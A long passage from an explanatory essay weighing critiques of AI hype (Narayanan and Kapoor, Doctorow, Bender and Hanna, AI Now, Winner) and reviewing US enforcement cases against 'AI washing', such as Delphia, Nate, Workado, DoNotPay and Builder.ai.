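The new line helps answer an obvious objection to the old one, which is that generative tools fail too, as White found with Copilot. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and others that proposes measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. If two agents each complete 90% of their tasks, but one always fails at database work and the other fails at random, a programmer can plan around only the first agent's failures.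 Users of generative tools can at least often notice a failure. A programmer can run the code within minutes, but an employer never finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done.

Critics object to the word "normal" for opposing reasons. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 response from a writer worried about superintelligent AI, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. The education technology critic Audrey Watters (2026) rejects the term in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, where she sees it as very different rhetoric from the talk of snake oil that made the pair known.

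### Centaurs and reverse centaurs

Doctorow's *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* came out in June 2026. The publisher's description on The Portobello Bookshop's website defines a centaur as a person who chooses to use technology to help with things that matter to them, and a reverse centaur as a person "conscripted to serve as a helper" to a machine. Another version of the description, which the blog Progressive Geographies posted in July, gives the examples of a driver made to deliver all day without stopping and a programmer who has to review impossible amounts of AI-written code.

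Doctorow illustrates both terms with the same software, which looks for tumours on X-rays. In the centaur version, a hospital keeps all its radiologists and gives them the software as a second opinion. When it flags something a radiologist has missed, the radiologist looks again. The hospital spends more and gets through slightly fewer X-rays a day, but finds more tumours. In the reverse-centaur version, the hospital dismisses most of its radiologists. The few who remain approve the software's readings faster than anyone could check them, and take the blame when it misses a cancer. Doctorow expects sellers to push this version, because the savings on salaries would pay for the software.

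It matters who decides, because radiologists have reason to use the software where it helps and ignore it where it doesn't, while a manager who wants to cut the wage bill has no such reason. But the example depends on the assumption that the software is worth consulting. Suppose 1,000 X-rays contain ten tumours and a radiologist working alone finds eight. If the software flags thirty images, including one of the missed tumours, the radiologist can find that tumour by looking again at thirty images. If it has to flag three hundred to catch the same one, the radiologist may reasonably prefer to work without it. And if the software alone would find all ten, with few false alarms, a patient might well choose the hospital that relies on it, even if the radiologists there are miserable. Who controls the software doesn't determine how well it works, but radiologists can limit the damage from bad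 software if they are free to switch it off, which they can't do if they have a quota to meet.

Reviewers have mostly liked the book more than its vocabulary. Washington Monthly's *Cory Doctorow Is Making Peace with AI* (2026) calls it a "companionable guide". Ethics Unwrapped, a programme at the University of Texas, finds it an entertaining introduction that settles none of the debates it covers. Thurrott's reviewer, in *The Reverse Centaur’s Guide to Life After AI by Cory Doctorow*, finds the term "reverse centaur" disappointing, especially from the man who coined "enshittification". *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur belongs inside AI safety* makes a more substantial complaint. Its author, a longtime fan, objects to Doctorow's cynicism about people who work to prevent dangers from advanced AI.

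### Software that screens job applicants

Hiring is a hard case for both approaches. Companies can receive thousands of applications for a job, and Narayanan told Princeton Alumni Weekly that traditional screening is breaking down under that volume. He also sees "a huge gap" between how sellers describe predictive hiring tools and what the tools can do. Kapoor told Princeton Engineering that tools that judge an applicant from a 30-second video "literally cannot work".

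The book's case against the video tools is that their makers have released no verifiable evidence that they work, and that life outcomes are extremely hard to predict. The lack of evidence is a strong reason not to buy one. The difficulty of prediction is a weaker reason here, because the Fragile Families contestants had to predict six years ahead from childhood data, while an employer wants to predict only the next year or two and can ask applicants to do a sample of the work. Inzlicht notes that assessments based on structured data predict job performance better than interviews in which managers follow their intuition. An employer who drops a scoring tool and goes back to such interviews may make worse hires.

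Employers also have difficulty finding out whether a tool works. HireVue, a hiring platform among Wang and colleagues' eight cases, is meant to predict how well applicants will do after joining a firm, but the firm can only observe this for the people it hires. If it hires only high scorers, it will never learn whether the low scorers would have done just as well. A firm can avoid this selection effect by hiring some people regardless of their scores and comparing their performance later.

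Replacing the scoring tool with a chatbot does not help either. A language model that ranks applicants by how well they will do is generative software doing a predictive task, and the Dutch contest gives no reason to expect it to predict better than older methods. But if the employer asks the same model which applicants mention a nursing licence, a recruiter can check the answer against the applications. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction therefore works better when people apply it to a tool's task than to the type of software.

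Doctorow's approach divides the same products differently. A recruiter who reads every application and then uses software to look for good candidates among the rejects is a centaur. A recruiter who has to approve five hundred automatic rejections an hour is a reverse centaur, even if the software only checks for nursing licences and does so accurately. There is little wrong with the licence checker under Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction, but the video tool is unacceptable even when the recruiter chose it freely and enjoys using it. Doctorow's test gives no reason to object to that use of the video tool if it considers only the recruiter.

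The test looks better when it includes the applicant. According to the publisher's text, people must ask whom a technology is "doing it for" and whom it is "doing it to", and the recruiter's freedom doesn't help an applicant whom the video tool rejects. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that applicants who object can apply elsewhere, but not if many employers use the same AI. People judged by a government cannot go elsewhere. Wang and colleagues describe a Dutch algorithm for detecting welfare fraud that led to false accusations against 30,000 parents. Many of the decisions were based on incorrect data, and the parents could not contest them.

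## The case that the technology cannot be separated from the business

Doctorow, Narayanan and Kapoor draw their lines in different places, but they all assume that people can keep a useful tool whatever they think of the company behind it. Other critics disagree, for reasons that often appear together and are easy to confuse. One is that "AI" is a sales label, so there is no single technology to keep. Another is that the tools could not exist in their present form without the business practices people want to separate them from. Critics also object to the phrase "just a tool" because it hides decisions that the makers built into the product. Much of this criticism is about whether anyone should use the tools, and would matter even if they worked perfectly.

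### Is there such a thing as AI?

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist and former Google employee Alex Hanna are the best-known critics of the term "AI". In *The AI Con* (2025), they call it a marketing term that sellers use when they can profit from making a product seem human. Bender gives a fuller history of the term in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article for an Oxford encyclopedia.

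The computer scientist John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" in a grant proposal for a two-month summer project at Dartmouth College in 1956. He and his three co-authors wanted to work on programming languages, artificial neurons, machines that improve themselves and several other problems. According to Bender, they needed a name that would cover all of this and appeal to the funder, while avoiding association with cybernetics, Norbert Wiener's neighbouring field.

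The name "AI" still covers systems with little in common. Bender's examples include systems that predict protein shapes, choose chess moves, translate, recommend products, match photographs of the same person, produce text, and supposedly recognise criminals from photographs of their faces. She argues that grouping them helps sellers because it suggests a single system that can do all of this, which would have to learn flexibly, as people do. She says they are in fact separate systems, each built for its own purpose.

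Chatbots are especially useful to companies selling AI, because people readily imagine a mind behind fluent language. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that followed simple rules for turning a user's statements into questions. If someone typed "You hate me", it could reply "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum expected that anyone who saw the rules would realise the program understood nothing, and he was shocked when his secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it. Bender draws on linguistics to explain that people make sense of a sentence by working out what its author must have meant, and do this by reflex even when there is no author. A good chatbot makes "AI" seem clever, and a company selling software that screens benefit claimants can take advantage of that impression by calling its product "AI" too.

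Bender told GeekWire that nobody would ever hear her say there are good things about AI. She accepts that automation has its uses, which she would judge case by case, but says "I don't think AI is a thing". If she is right, the premise that AI tools do some tasks well is flawed, because it lets people cite the success of a coding agent as evidence in favour of face-reading software. A critic who concedes that premise to sound reasonable therefore helps the salespeople.

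The obvious reply to Bender's argument is to name the specific system. White's results with Copilot, ChatGPT and Claude would mean the same if the term "AI" did not exist. Narayanan and Kapoor make much the same complaint about the word, using a comparison with bicycles and trucks, and still find some of the products useful. Bender's argument doesn't cast doubt on a result about a particular product, though it is a good reason to distrust general claims about what "AI" can do.

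*"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile review on a philosophy blog, replies instead that hardly any word has a precise definition, and that "a computer that performs cognitive tasks similar to those of humans" is good enough for AI. That may be true, but the definition covers both the software that screens claimants and the coding agent, so it doesn't help anyone decide which to buy.

Bender's claim that the systems are all purpose-built is also much less true of language models than of the other systems she lists. One model can translate the hotel's website, correct its booking code and draft a reply to an angry guest. It may do some of these jobs badly, and it is still a different system from the protein predictor, but a seller who calls it general-purpose is describing a real feature.

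### Are the critics describing old systems?

On the podcast *All Tomorrows*, Bender summed up her book with Hanna as "it's all fake", apart from the harms, which are real. She tests automation by asking what a tool automates, how its makers built it, whose labour went into it, whether those people were fairly paid, and whether its evaluation resembles the real task. She told GeekWire that generative AI fails this test. It came closest with dialogue for minor characters in video games, where nobody is looking for facts, though she thought biased characters would be a problem even there. A tool could fail the test on pay alone and still be useful.

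LLRX's *Book Review* (2025) says the book lumps older predictive software together with generative AI, and so counts the faults of credit scoring against chatbots. The computer scientist Marc Schroeder, who reviewed the book for CAUT, the Canadian association of university teachers, thinks it helps readers tell the systems apart. The first chapter supports his view, since it separates automation into making decisions, classifying, recommending, converting information from one format to another, and generating text and images. LLRX's complaint is fairer if it means that the book doesn't keep to these distinctions.

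A more serious charge is that the book is out of date. *"The AI Con" Con* says that the book's picture of AI would have been accurate in 2020, and that Bender and Hanna admit they don't use the technology. The review also objects that they describe language models as predictors of the next word and leave out the later training that gives the models further abilities. They can't be blamed for missing interactive coding agents, which arrived after they wrote the book in late 2024. But their examples are not a sound basis for judging what the tools can do two years later, after a good deal of what sceptics doubted has come true.

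In her more recent encyclopedia article, Bender still holds that language models are "only manipulating linguistic form". Even if she is right, a tool that only manipulates form can do useful work. White's file converter would have worked whether or not ChatGPT understood what a blog is. The media scholar Luke Munn, in *Is AI a con?*, is sympathetic to the book but thinks that a simulation of thinking is sufficient in many domains. He calls attacking the intelligence of AI "a losing move", because managers and investors have too much at stake in the technology to be deterred by it.

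Bender has better evidence on testing. She cites research by Deborah Raji and colleagues, who found that most work on AI, including proposed regulation, assumes that systems work as their sellers claim, an assumption that generally lacks support. They collected documented failures, including systems that attempted impossible tasks, had engineering faults or broke down in ordinary use. The failures are evidence about whether tools work, and they support Bender's demand for severe testing before anyone relies on them, but they don't show how a given tool would do in such a test.

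Bender and Hanna sometimes seem not to care whether an AI tool gives good results. LLRX describes an interview in which the podcast host Alex Kantrowitz told them that ChatGPT had helped him make the most of a short holiday in Paris. They advised Kantrowitz, who doesn't speak French, to look at French newspapers and ask people in the city for tips. Talking to Parisians may well be a better way to see Paris, but they didn't address whether ChatGPT's suggestions had been any good.

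### What it takes to make a language model

People can accept that AI tools work and still argue that the tools cannot be separated from the business. The AI Now Institute, a research group that campaigns against the power of technology companies, makes the strongest case by an institution for this view in *Artificial Power* (2025). It says that AI as a field is "constituted by the logics of a few dominant tech firms", meaning that the technology would have looked quite different without those companies.

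According to AI Now, the turning point came around 2012, when it became clear that existing methods worked much better with more data and computing power. The largest technology companies already controlled most of both, and they quickly hired the people who knew how to use them. Research then concentrated on bigger and bigger models, which only these companies could afford. Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded AI Now, had already made this argument in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021). She attributes the celebrated advances of the previous decade mainly to concentrated data and computing power, and calls modern AI "fundamentally dependent on corporate resources and business practices".

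A developer has to pay for training before it knows whether the model will sell, as *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out, and then keep paying to run and update it. Even OpenAI needed a richer partner. In *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, AI Now describes OpenAI's early deal with Microsoft, which supplied computing power at a fraction of the usual cost in return for a share of OpenAI's future revenue and a commitment to spend billions on Microsoft's cloud services.

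The models also need text, most of which their developers have not paid for. In *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, the astronomer P. K. G. Williams (2026) compares this with the enclosure movement. Between about 1600 and 1800, English landowners turned common land, where villagers had rights to graze animals and gather firewood, into private property. Williams regards scientific papers, free software and the rest of shared culture as a modern commons that AI companies are turning into private wealth, and cites an OpenAI legal filing which said it would be impossible to train today's leading models without copyrighted material. The comparison doesn't depend on AI being useless, and Williams says it is "no longer tenable" to call the technology all smoke and mirrors.

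*Position* (2026) cites an estimate by Kandpal and Raffel that paying people conservative wages to produce a model's training text would cost between 10 and 1,000 times as much as training the model. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that would be between $1 billion and $100 billion. Williams estimates that the whole industry is now paying the people who wrote the material an amount in the low billions, mostly through a settlement of about $1.5 billion between Anthropic and book authors.

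Williams infers from these costs that the text accounts for most of the models' value, which doesn't follow. The cost of writing something again is a poor measure of what it adds to a particular model, and companies that start from much the same public text end up with models of different quality. But the argument depends only on the text being indispensable, which OpenAI concedes in its filing. The comparison with enclosure has a weakness too, since villagers lost the use of the field, while a web page is still there after a company has copied it. Williams accepts that the two kinds of enclosure work differently, but sees a further harm in "slop spam", the flood of poor AI output that undermines the communities that maintain the commons.

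People also have to label the data and rate the models' answers. Bender cites an estimate that about 80% of the effort in making a machine-learning product is data work. Much of this work is unpaid, and the rest is typically insecure and very badly paid. Studies cited in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) found that annotation centres constantly measure their workers' speed, volume and accuracy against daily targets. The companies that supply data workers to AI developers can become very valuable. Mercor, which finds specialists such as doctors and lawyers to produce training data, reached a valuation of $10 billion in late 2025.

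A common reply is that an unjust origin doesn't show that a tool fails. *"The AI Con" Con* points out that a eugenicist founded Planned Parenthood, and that this tells people little about whether it is a good institution now. The reply is right about whether tools work, since an agent trained on pirated books can correct the arrival times on the hotel's website as well as one trained on licensed books. But Williams and AI Now don't claim otherwise. AI Now says its warning holds "whether or not the technology even works well", and that people should ask whether OpenAI's power is good for society instead of whether ChatGPT is useful.

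Their argument is about whether people should use the tools, and how the tools were made can matter to that question, especially while the practices continue. A customer's subscription helps pay for the next model, which will need more text and more data workers. If the developers had compensated everyone and changed their methods, the objection would be much weaker. White already counts these harms against AI.

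AI Now's claim about the field as a whole is harder to defend. Its own co-executive director, Sarah Myers West, says in *What If Tech Execs Don't Really Need All These Data Centers* that there are "many different ways of building AI", some of them more efficient. If so, the dependence on a few giant companies applies to today's leading products, and different laws or funding could change it, which is presumably why AI Now campaigns about it.

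### Running a model without its seller

Open-weight models partly separate the technology from the business. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers set in training, for anyone to download. A small model with 8 billion weights, compressed to half a byte each, takes up about 4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. A model with a trillion weights at the same compression would take up 500 gigabytes and need specialised machines, which the user could own or rent.

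If the hotel runs such a model on its own computers, its booking records can stay on them, so the programmer no longer has to trust a company's promises about the records. The developer can't withdraw the hotel's copy, raise its price or change how it behaves. The protection against changes in behaviour matters to anyone who has tested the model.

The business can affect whether a hosted tool works, even after the user has tested it. LLRX agrees with Bender and Hanna that chatbots will almost certainly get worse as their owners let advertisers pay to influence the answers. That is a forecast, but a company that runs a model on its own computers can make such a change at any time, whereas a downloaded copy stays the same. After such a change, the programmer's tests from March would be a poor guide to how the agent performs in June.

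Open weights do much less to change how the model was made. Someone still had to pay for the training, which at the largest scale costs far more than most universities or charities could afford, and the company that published one model may keep the next one to itself. The training text also usually comes from the same sources that closed models use. GeekWire's reporter says his book about Pluto was among the works used to train Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta. Downloading the model frees the user from Meta's control but doesn't address the use of his book.

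### Are tools neutral?

McCallum's defence of coding tools is titled *It's just a tool*. People who say this often mean that a tool is neither good nor bad until someone uses it. The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that machines can embody particular forms of power and authority, and that people should judge them for this as well as for their efficiency.

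One of his examples is the McCormick harvesting-machine factory in Chicago. In the 1880s its owner wanted to break the foundry workers' union, so the company installed new moulding machines that unskilled workers could operate. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and the company abandoned them after three years, but by then it had destroyed the union.

*"The AI Con" Con* finds a contradiction in *The AI Con*. If AI produces useless slop, the reviewer asks, how can it be replacing writers? An example from translation in Bender's article helps resolve this. After ChatGPT appeared, translators' usual work dwindled, and some of the offers that replaced it were for correcting machine translations, which pays less without being correspondingly easier. An employer can use a tool to cut pay even if it translates worse than a person. But the tool must then be of some use to the employer,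 so "it's all fake" is an exaggeration.

Nobody has to intend the harm. Winner also describes a mechanical tomato harvester that researchers at the University of California developed. It picked tomatoes cheaply, but only large farms could afford it, and the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. The machine worked well and still moved an industry into fewer hands. (Later scholars have disputed Winner's most famous example, that the planner Robert Moses built low bridges on Long Island to keep out buses and the poorer people who rode them.)

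AI developers make choices of this kind too. Bender points out that chatbots take turns in conversation and call themselves "I", which encourages users to imagine a mind. Munn writes that after people complained that image generators showed too little diversity, OpenAI secretly added words such as "Asian" or "Black" to users' requests. Google's Gemini seems to have used a similar method, and caused a backlash when it produced Vikings with South Asian features. Removing the extra words would not make a generator neutral, because its pictures would then follow whatever was most common in the training data. Munn concludes that models are "political and never disinterested".

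Defenders of neutrality can answer that the same tool often serves opposite purposes. In Doctorow's example, X-ray software helps radiologists in one hospital and replaces them in another. This is a good argument against the view that design settles everything, but Winner did not hold that view. He distinguished technologies that leave people a choice from those that seem to require a particular kind of organisation, such as the atomic bomb, which needs a strict chain of command. Training the largest language models may be closer to the bomb in this respect, since few organisations can pay for it, but running a small model on a laptop is not.

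Winner's argument counts more against calling a technology "just a tool" than against separating it from the business. A public university developed the tomato harvester, and a charity building a chatbot would also have to decide whether the chatbot called itself "I". These choices are part of the tool, so people can examine them without first judging the company. If one coding agent asks permission before changing the hotel's live booking database and another doesn't, the two might complete the same number of tasks in a test, but the hotel's programmer would have good reason to prefer the one that asks.

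## When exaggeration becomes fraud

Some companies have advertised AI that they never built, and American prosecutors accuse one founder of secretly using call-centre workers to do what his software was supposed to do. This kind of AI washing misstates facts about the present, which people can check. In the United States, three federal bodies do most of the checking. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices advertising and trade practices, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices what companies and financial advisers tell investors, and the Department of Justice brings criminal charges.

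### What the government has to prove

All three rely on general laws against deception, most of them decades old. When the FTC announced a group of AI cases called Operation AI Comply in September 2024, then-chair Lina Khan said there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books", according to The Hill's *FTC targets deceptive AI claims in new crackdown*.

The founder who made four remarks to an investor over lunch would fare differently under each law. The remark about "the most exciting coding tool in the world" is puffery, which is safe under all of them. The claim that the agent makes programmers 40% faster, a speedup no one measured, is riskier.

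If the founder puts the 40% figure in an advertisement, the FTC can act under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". An advertisement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something material, meaning likely to affect whether they buy. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the founder meant to mislead anyone. A company must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, a requirement called substantiation. Without that basis, the founder breaks the law when the advertisement appears, even if a later study finds that programmers really are 40% faster.

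The customers are banks, but Fleischaker (2026) points out in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* that the same standards apply when a company advertises to other businesses. Fleischaker also describes how the National Advertising Division, an American self-regulatory body for advertising, objects to productivity claims based on users' perceptions instead of measurements. By that standard, a survey in which developers say how many hours they save would not support the founder's 40% claim.

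Fraud is harder to prove. To convict the founder of securities fraud, or of wire fraud (a scheme to get money by deceit using electronic communications), a prosecutor would have to convince a jury that the founder meant to deceive investors about something material, meaning something a reasonable investor would probably consider important. The lie that two hundred banks already pay for the agent meets both requirements, but the 40% figure meets them only if the prosecutor can show what the founder knew.

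The SEC brings civil cases, which require less proof than criminal ones. It usually has to show that a person lied or was reckless, but firms that give investment advice can break the law on advisers just by being careless.

Most failed forecasts never become legal cases, so Fleischaker advises companies to distinguish what their product can do from what they are still working on.

### AI that advisers hardly used

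The SEC brought its first AI-washing cases against two investment advisers. Delphia, in Toronto, said from 2019 to 2023 that it fed its clients' data into machine-learning software that helped choose its investments. It boasted that its AI could "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big". The SEC (2024) objected to the factual claim behind this apparent puffery, because Delphia did not have the AI capabilities it described. Global Predictions, in San Francisco, falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and misrepresented its forecasts as AI-driven. According to Davis Polk's *Investment Management & Funds Regulatory Update* (2024), neither firm had developed the AI it promised.

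Delphia agreed to pay $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC didn't mention in its announcement how the clients' investments performed, and the firms' statements would have been false even if every client had made money.

### People doing the work of software

The prosecution of Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping company Nate, is more serious. According to the Department of Justice's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, a customer buying sneakers from any online shop could tap "buy" in Nate's app, and AI would supposedly choose the size, enter the billing and shipping details and confirm the order. Saniger told investors that the app worked "without human intervention", apart from a few unusual cases.

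According to the indictment, the true rate of automation was "effectively zero". Hundreds of contractors in the Philippines placed the orders by hand. Saniger had bought some AI technology and hired data scientists to develop it, but it never completed purchases consistently. In late 2021, as the holidays approached, he had engineers write simple bots to handle some orders, although he had repeatedly said that Nate didn't use bots. He raised more than $40 million from investors.

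Prosecutors charged Saniger in April 2025 with one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of twenty years. Leiva's *SEC and DOJ Warm Up to Enforcement Over AI Washing* reports that the SEC filed a parallel civil suit. These are accusations, and Saniger is presumed innocent unless convicted. Much of the indictment is about what he knew. It alleges that he restricted access to the dashboard showing the automation rate, told employees to keep the rate secret, and called it a trade secret when people asked.

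Nate is an awkward case for the rule that users can rely on results they have checked themselves. A customer who tested the app would have received the right sneakers and concluded that the AI worked. Checking the order doesn't show whether software or a person placed it. That difference matters a great deal to investors, because software can handle a million more orders cheaply and a call centre can't. It also matters to customers who don't want strangers entering their card details.

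### Accuracy figures and robot lawyers

Workado sold a tool to detect whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing on general-purpose content found it 53% accurate, and Christopher Mufarrige, the agency's head of consumer protection, said the product did "no better than a coin toss".

Whether the detector was no better than a coin toss depends on how often it also flagged human writing as AI. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) says that it correctly classified about 53% of AI-generated text that was not academic. Suppose a teacher checks 100 essays by AI and 100 by students. A detector that catches 53 of the AI essays is about as good as a coin if it wrongly accuses 50 students, but if it accuses only two, it is still informative, even though it misses a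 lot of cheating. Either way, 98% was far from the truth for the marketing copy that Workado's customers submitted. The FTC alleges that the underlying model was trained to classify only academic writing, so the figure may have been less wrong for essays.

The FTC could allege that the claim was false, misleading or unsubstantiated without deciding whether anyone had invented the number. Under the final order, which the FTC approved in August 2025, Workado must have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work. It must also tell eligible customers about the settlement, but the published terms don't require it to pay anything. *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), by lawyers at Crowell & Moring, notes that the standards for such evidence are still developing.

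DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC charged that the company never tested whether the chatbot's documents and advice were as good as a human lawyer's, and never hired lawyers to check them. DoNotPay had to pay $193,000, warn people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop claiming that its service could match a lawyer unless it had evidence. It settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

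The FTC's summary of the case says that the product "failed to live up to its lofty claims". The allegation about testing is narrower. It shows that DoNotPay had no grounds for comparing its chatbot with a lawyer, but not how often the chatbot was wrong. The chatbot might still have written a good letter about a parking ticket.

### AI as bait

Air AI sold services and licences to entrepreneurs and small businesses. The FTC sued the company and its three owners in August 2025. Only one of the four main charges the FTC lists mentions how well the services worked. The others are about promises of large earnings, refund guarantees that the company didn't honour, and paperwork that the law requires from anyone selling a business opportunity. Most of the complaint could also apply to a company that made the same promises about a product without AI.

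Air AI's owners settled in March 2026. The order includes an $18 million judgment, but they owe only $50,000 because they could not pay the full amount. It also bans them from selling business opportunities. Arnold & Porter's *FTC Unveils Expanded Crackdown on AI Abuses* (2024) says that four of the first five Operation AI Comply cases "would be unremarkable except for the connection to AI". Several of those four were get-rich-quick schemes too.

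Some swindlers have no product. Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026) reports that hundreds of small investors lost more than $15 million in fake AI stock-trading schemes.

### Enforcement in 2026

The change of administration in January 2025 did not end these cases. The FTC's new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told the Senate in April 2026 that pursuing deceptive companies encourages growth in the AI market. By May the FTC had filed thirteen AI-washing cases since 2024, and seven of the latest eight were about claims made to other businesses, according to DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026). Fleischaker counts more than a dozen in 2025 alone. The two figures can't both be right for the same kind of case, so the two law firms probably define AI washing differently.

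The thirteenth case on DLA Piper's list was against Cox Media Group and two smaller marketing firms. They offered local businesses a service called "Active Listening", which was supposed to use AI to pick out relevant conversations overheard by phones and other smart devices, and aim advertisements at the speakers. The FTC alleges that the service didn't listen to anyone, and that the companies bought email lists from data brokers and resold them at a large markup. Cox agreed to pay $880,000 and the other two $25,000 each, and the FTC made the orders final in August, as MLex's *US FTC finalizes orders with Cox, two other firms* (2026) reports. The companies neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

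The programmer Simon Willison (2026) suspects that the service began as a fancy name for ordinary advert targeting and the marketing team then got carried away with the metaphor. If so, some of the people involved may have believed some of their own claims. That belief would matter in a fraud trial, but it is no defence to the FTC's charge of deception. The FTC adds that if the service had worked as advertised, recording people at home without proper consent would itself have been illegal.

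The sums are small compared with what a company can raise with a false claim. One reason is that the FTC has limited power to obtain money. DLA Piper explains that without a settlement, the FTC would have had to win an administrative case against Cox and then sue in federal court. Investors can also sue, and Fleischaker says they have filed several AI-washing suits against public companies in 2026.

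The SEC may be turning to larger targets. Its enforcement chief, David Woodcock, told Reuters that the agency was examining what AI companies disclose to investors, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that the agency is looking for companies that fail to properly disclose their use of AI, and for people who use AI to dupe social media users.

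### Rytr and tools that other people might misuse

The main change in policy concerns Rytr, a company that nobody accused of exaggerating. It sold an AI writing assistant that could write customer reviews, among other things. In its 2024 complaint, the FTC said that the tool produced detailed, genuine-sounding reviews with little effort from the user, and that some subscribers had generated hundreds or even thousands. The FTC argued that Rytr was giving people the means to deceive shoppers. To settle, Rytr agreed to stop offering any service for generating reviews. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, dissented.

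On 22 December 2025 the FTC voted 2–0 to cancel the Rytr settlement. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, this was the agency's first action under President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directs the FTC to review past orders that burden AI innovation.

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lists three situations in which a supplier can be liable for deception by its customers: it wrote the misleading material itself, its product is inherently deceptive, or it knows or has reason to know that a customer will use the product to break the law. Rytr had written no misleading advertisements. Its tool had honest uses, such as drafting a review that a real customer then edits. The complaint never alleged that Rytr knew of any misuse, or even that anyone had published the reviews. Ferguson had argued in 2024 that the theory behind the complaint would apply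 equally to the makers of pencils, printers and typewriters.

The comparison with pencils is weak because Rytr, unlike a pencil, had a setting specifically for customer reviews. It is also hard to think of an honest reason for one subscriber to need thousands of them. The point about knowledge is stronger. If the FTC had shown that Rytr saw those thousands of reviews going onto shopping sites and kept the account open, the case would have fitted the order's own description of a liable supplier. The FTC also had to show that the service was likely to cause substantial harm that its benefits did not outweigh, and the complaint offered very little evidence of either.

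Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) reads the decision as a shift from policing the technology to policing the people who publish fake reviews. The FTC has kept the underlying doctrine. In May it accused Cox's two partners of supplying the sales pitches and marketing materials that Cox used to mislead its customers, which DLA Piper considers a traditional use of the doctrine. The FTC is now unlikely to act against a company merely because some customers might use its AI tool to deceive people, but the company can still be liable if it supplies the deceptive claims itself.

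### Builder.ai

Builder.ai is harder to classify, because people have accused it of two deceptions and the more famous accusation has less evidence. The London company sold custom apps to businesses. A customer described an app to an assistant called Natasha, software divided the order into standard parts, and human developers, many of them in India, assembled it. Builder.ai raised more than $450 million from investors including Microsoft, and collapsed in May 2025.

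Bloomberg reported that Builder.ai had estimated its 2024 revenue at about $220 million and then cut the figure to roughly a quarter of that. It also reported that Builder.ai and an Indian company, VerSe Innovation, had billed each other for similar amounts over several years, sometimes for services that neither delivered. If two companies each bill the other for $10 million, the payments cancel out, but both can report $10 million in sales. VerSe denied the allegation.

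The other story spread much further. Soon after the collapse, a post on X claimed that Natasha was really 700 Indian engineers pretending to be AI, and news sites around the world repeated it. Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, interviewed former employees and concluded that it was false. They told him that the company had built a real code generator using language models, and that its human developers did ordinary work on customers' apps. The story is also implausible because a coding assistant writes a page of code in seconds, faster than a hidden engineer could type it.

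A better-supported report dates from 2019, when Builder.ai was called Engineer.ai. The Wall Street Journal cited current and former staff who said that the company exaggerated its AI and relied on human engineers for most of the work. That would be AI washing if it was true and the company told investors otherwise. But employing hundreds of developers doesn't prove deception. Builder.ai openly sold their work as part of the service, whereas Saniger's alleged crime was telling investors that people weren't doing the work.

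If the accounting allegations against Builder.ai are true, the company committed the same kind of fraud as the lie about two hundred banks, and a company with excellent software could have done it too. The Department of Justice's *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors* (2024) reports similar charges, that Joanna Smith-Griffin, who founded the education company AllHere, deceived investors about its revenue and customers. People who cite Builder.ai as proof that AI is secretly human labour are relying on the least supported part of the story.

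### What these cases prove

Each case is evidence about one product. Workado's 53% doesn't show how well other detectors work, and Delphia's missing software isn't evidence about firms that really use machine learning to invest. The cases also can't show how common AI washing is, because regulators choose which companies to pursue. Thirteen FTC cases could be most of the problem or a tiny part of it. Most of the companies settled without admitting anything, so no court tested the evidence against them.

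The cases do suggest that hype and fraud are related. Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC when it charged the two advisers, said that new technologies create buzz among investors and then attract false claims. An investor who has spent a year hearing that AI will soon do everything is less likely to ask to see Nate's dashboard. Enthusiasts can therefore make a swindler's story easier to believe without saying anything false themselves.

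Officials also argue that false claims hurt companies whose AI works. Mufarrige said such claims make it harder for legitimate providers to reach customers, and the prosecutors in the Nate case said such deception diverts money from legitimate startups. Both arguments depend on real AI being worth paying for. Saniger's investors evidently thought it was, but their investment shows only that they wanted the technology, not that anyone could build it.

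In Nate's case there is better evidence that the idea was possible. In January 2025, three months before the indictment, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that could order groceries through ordinary websites, though it handed control back to the user to enter payment details. That doesn't help Saniger, because he is charged with telling investors that his own app could already do this in 2021.

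## When a claim dismissed as hype comes true

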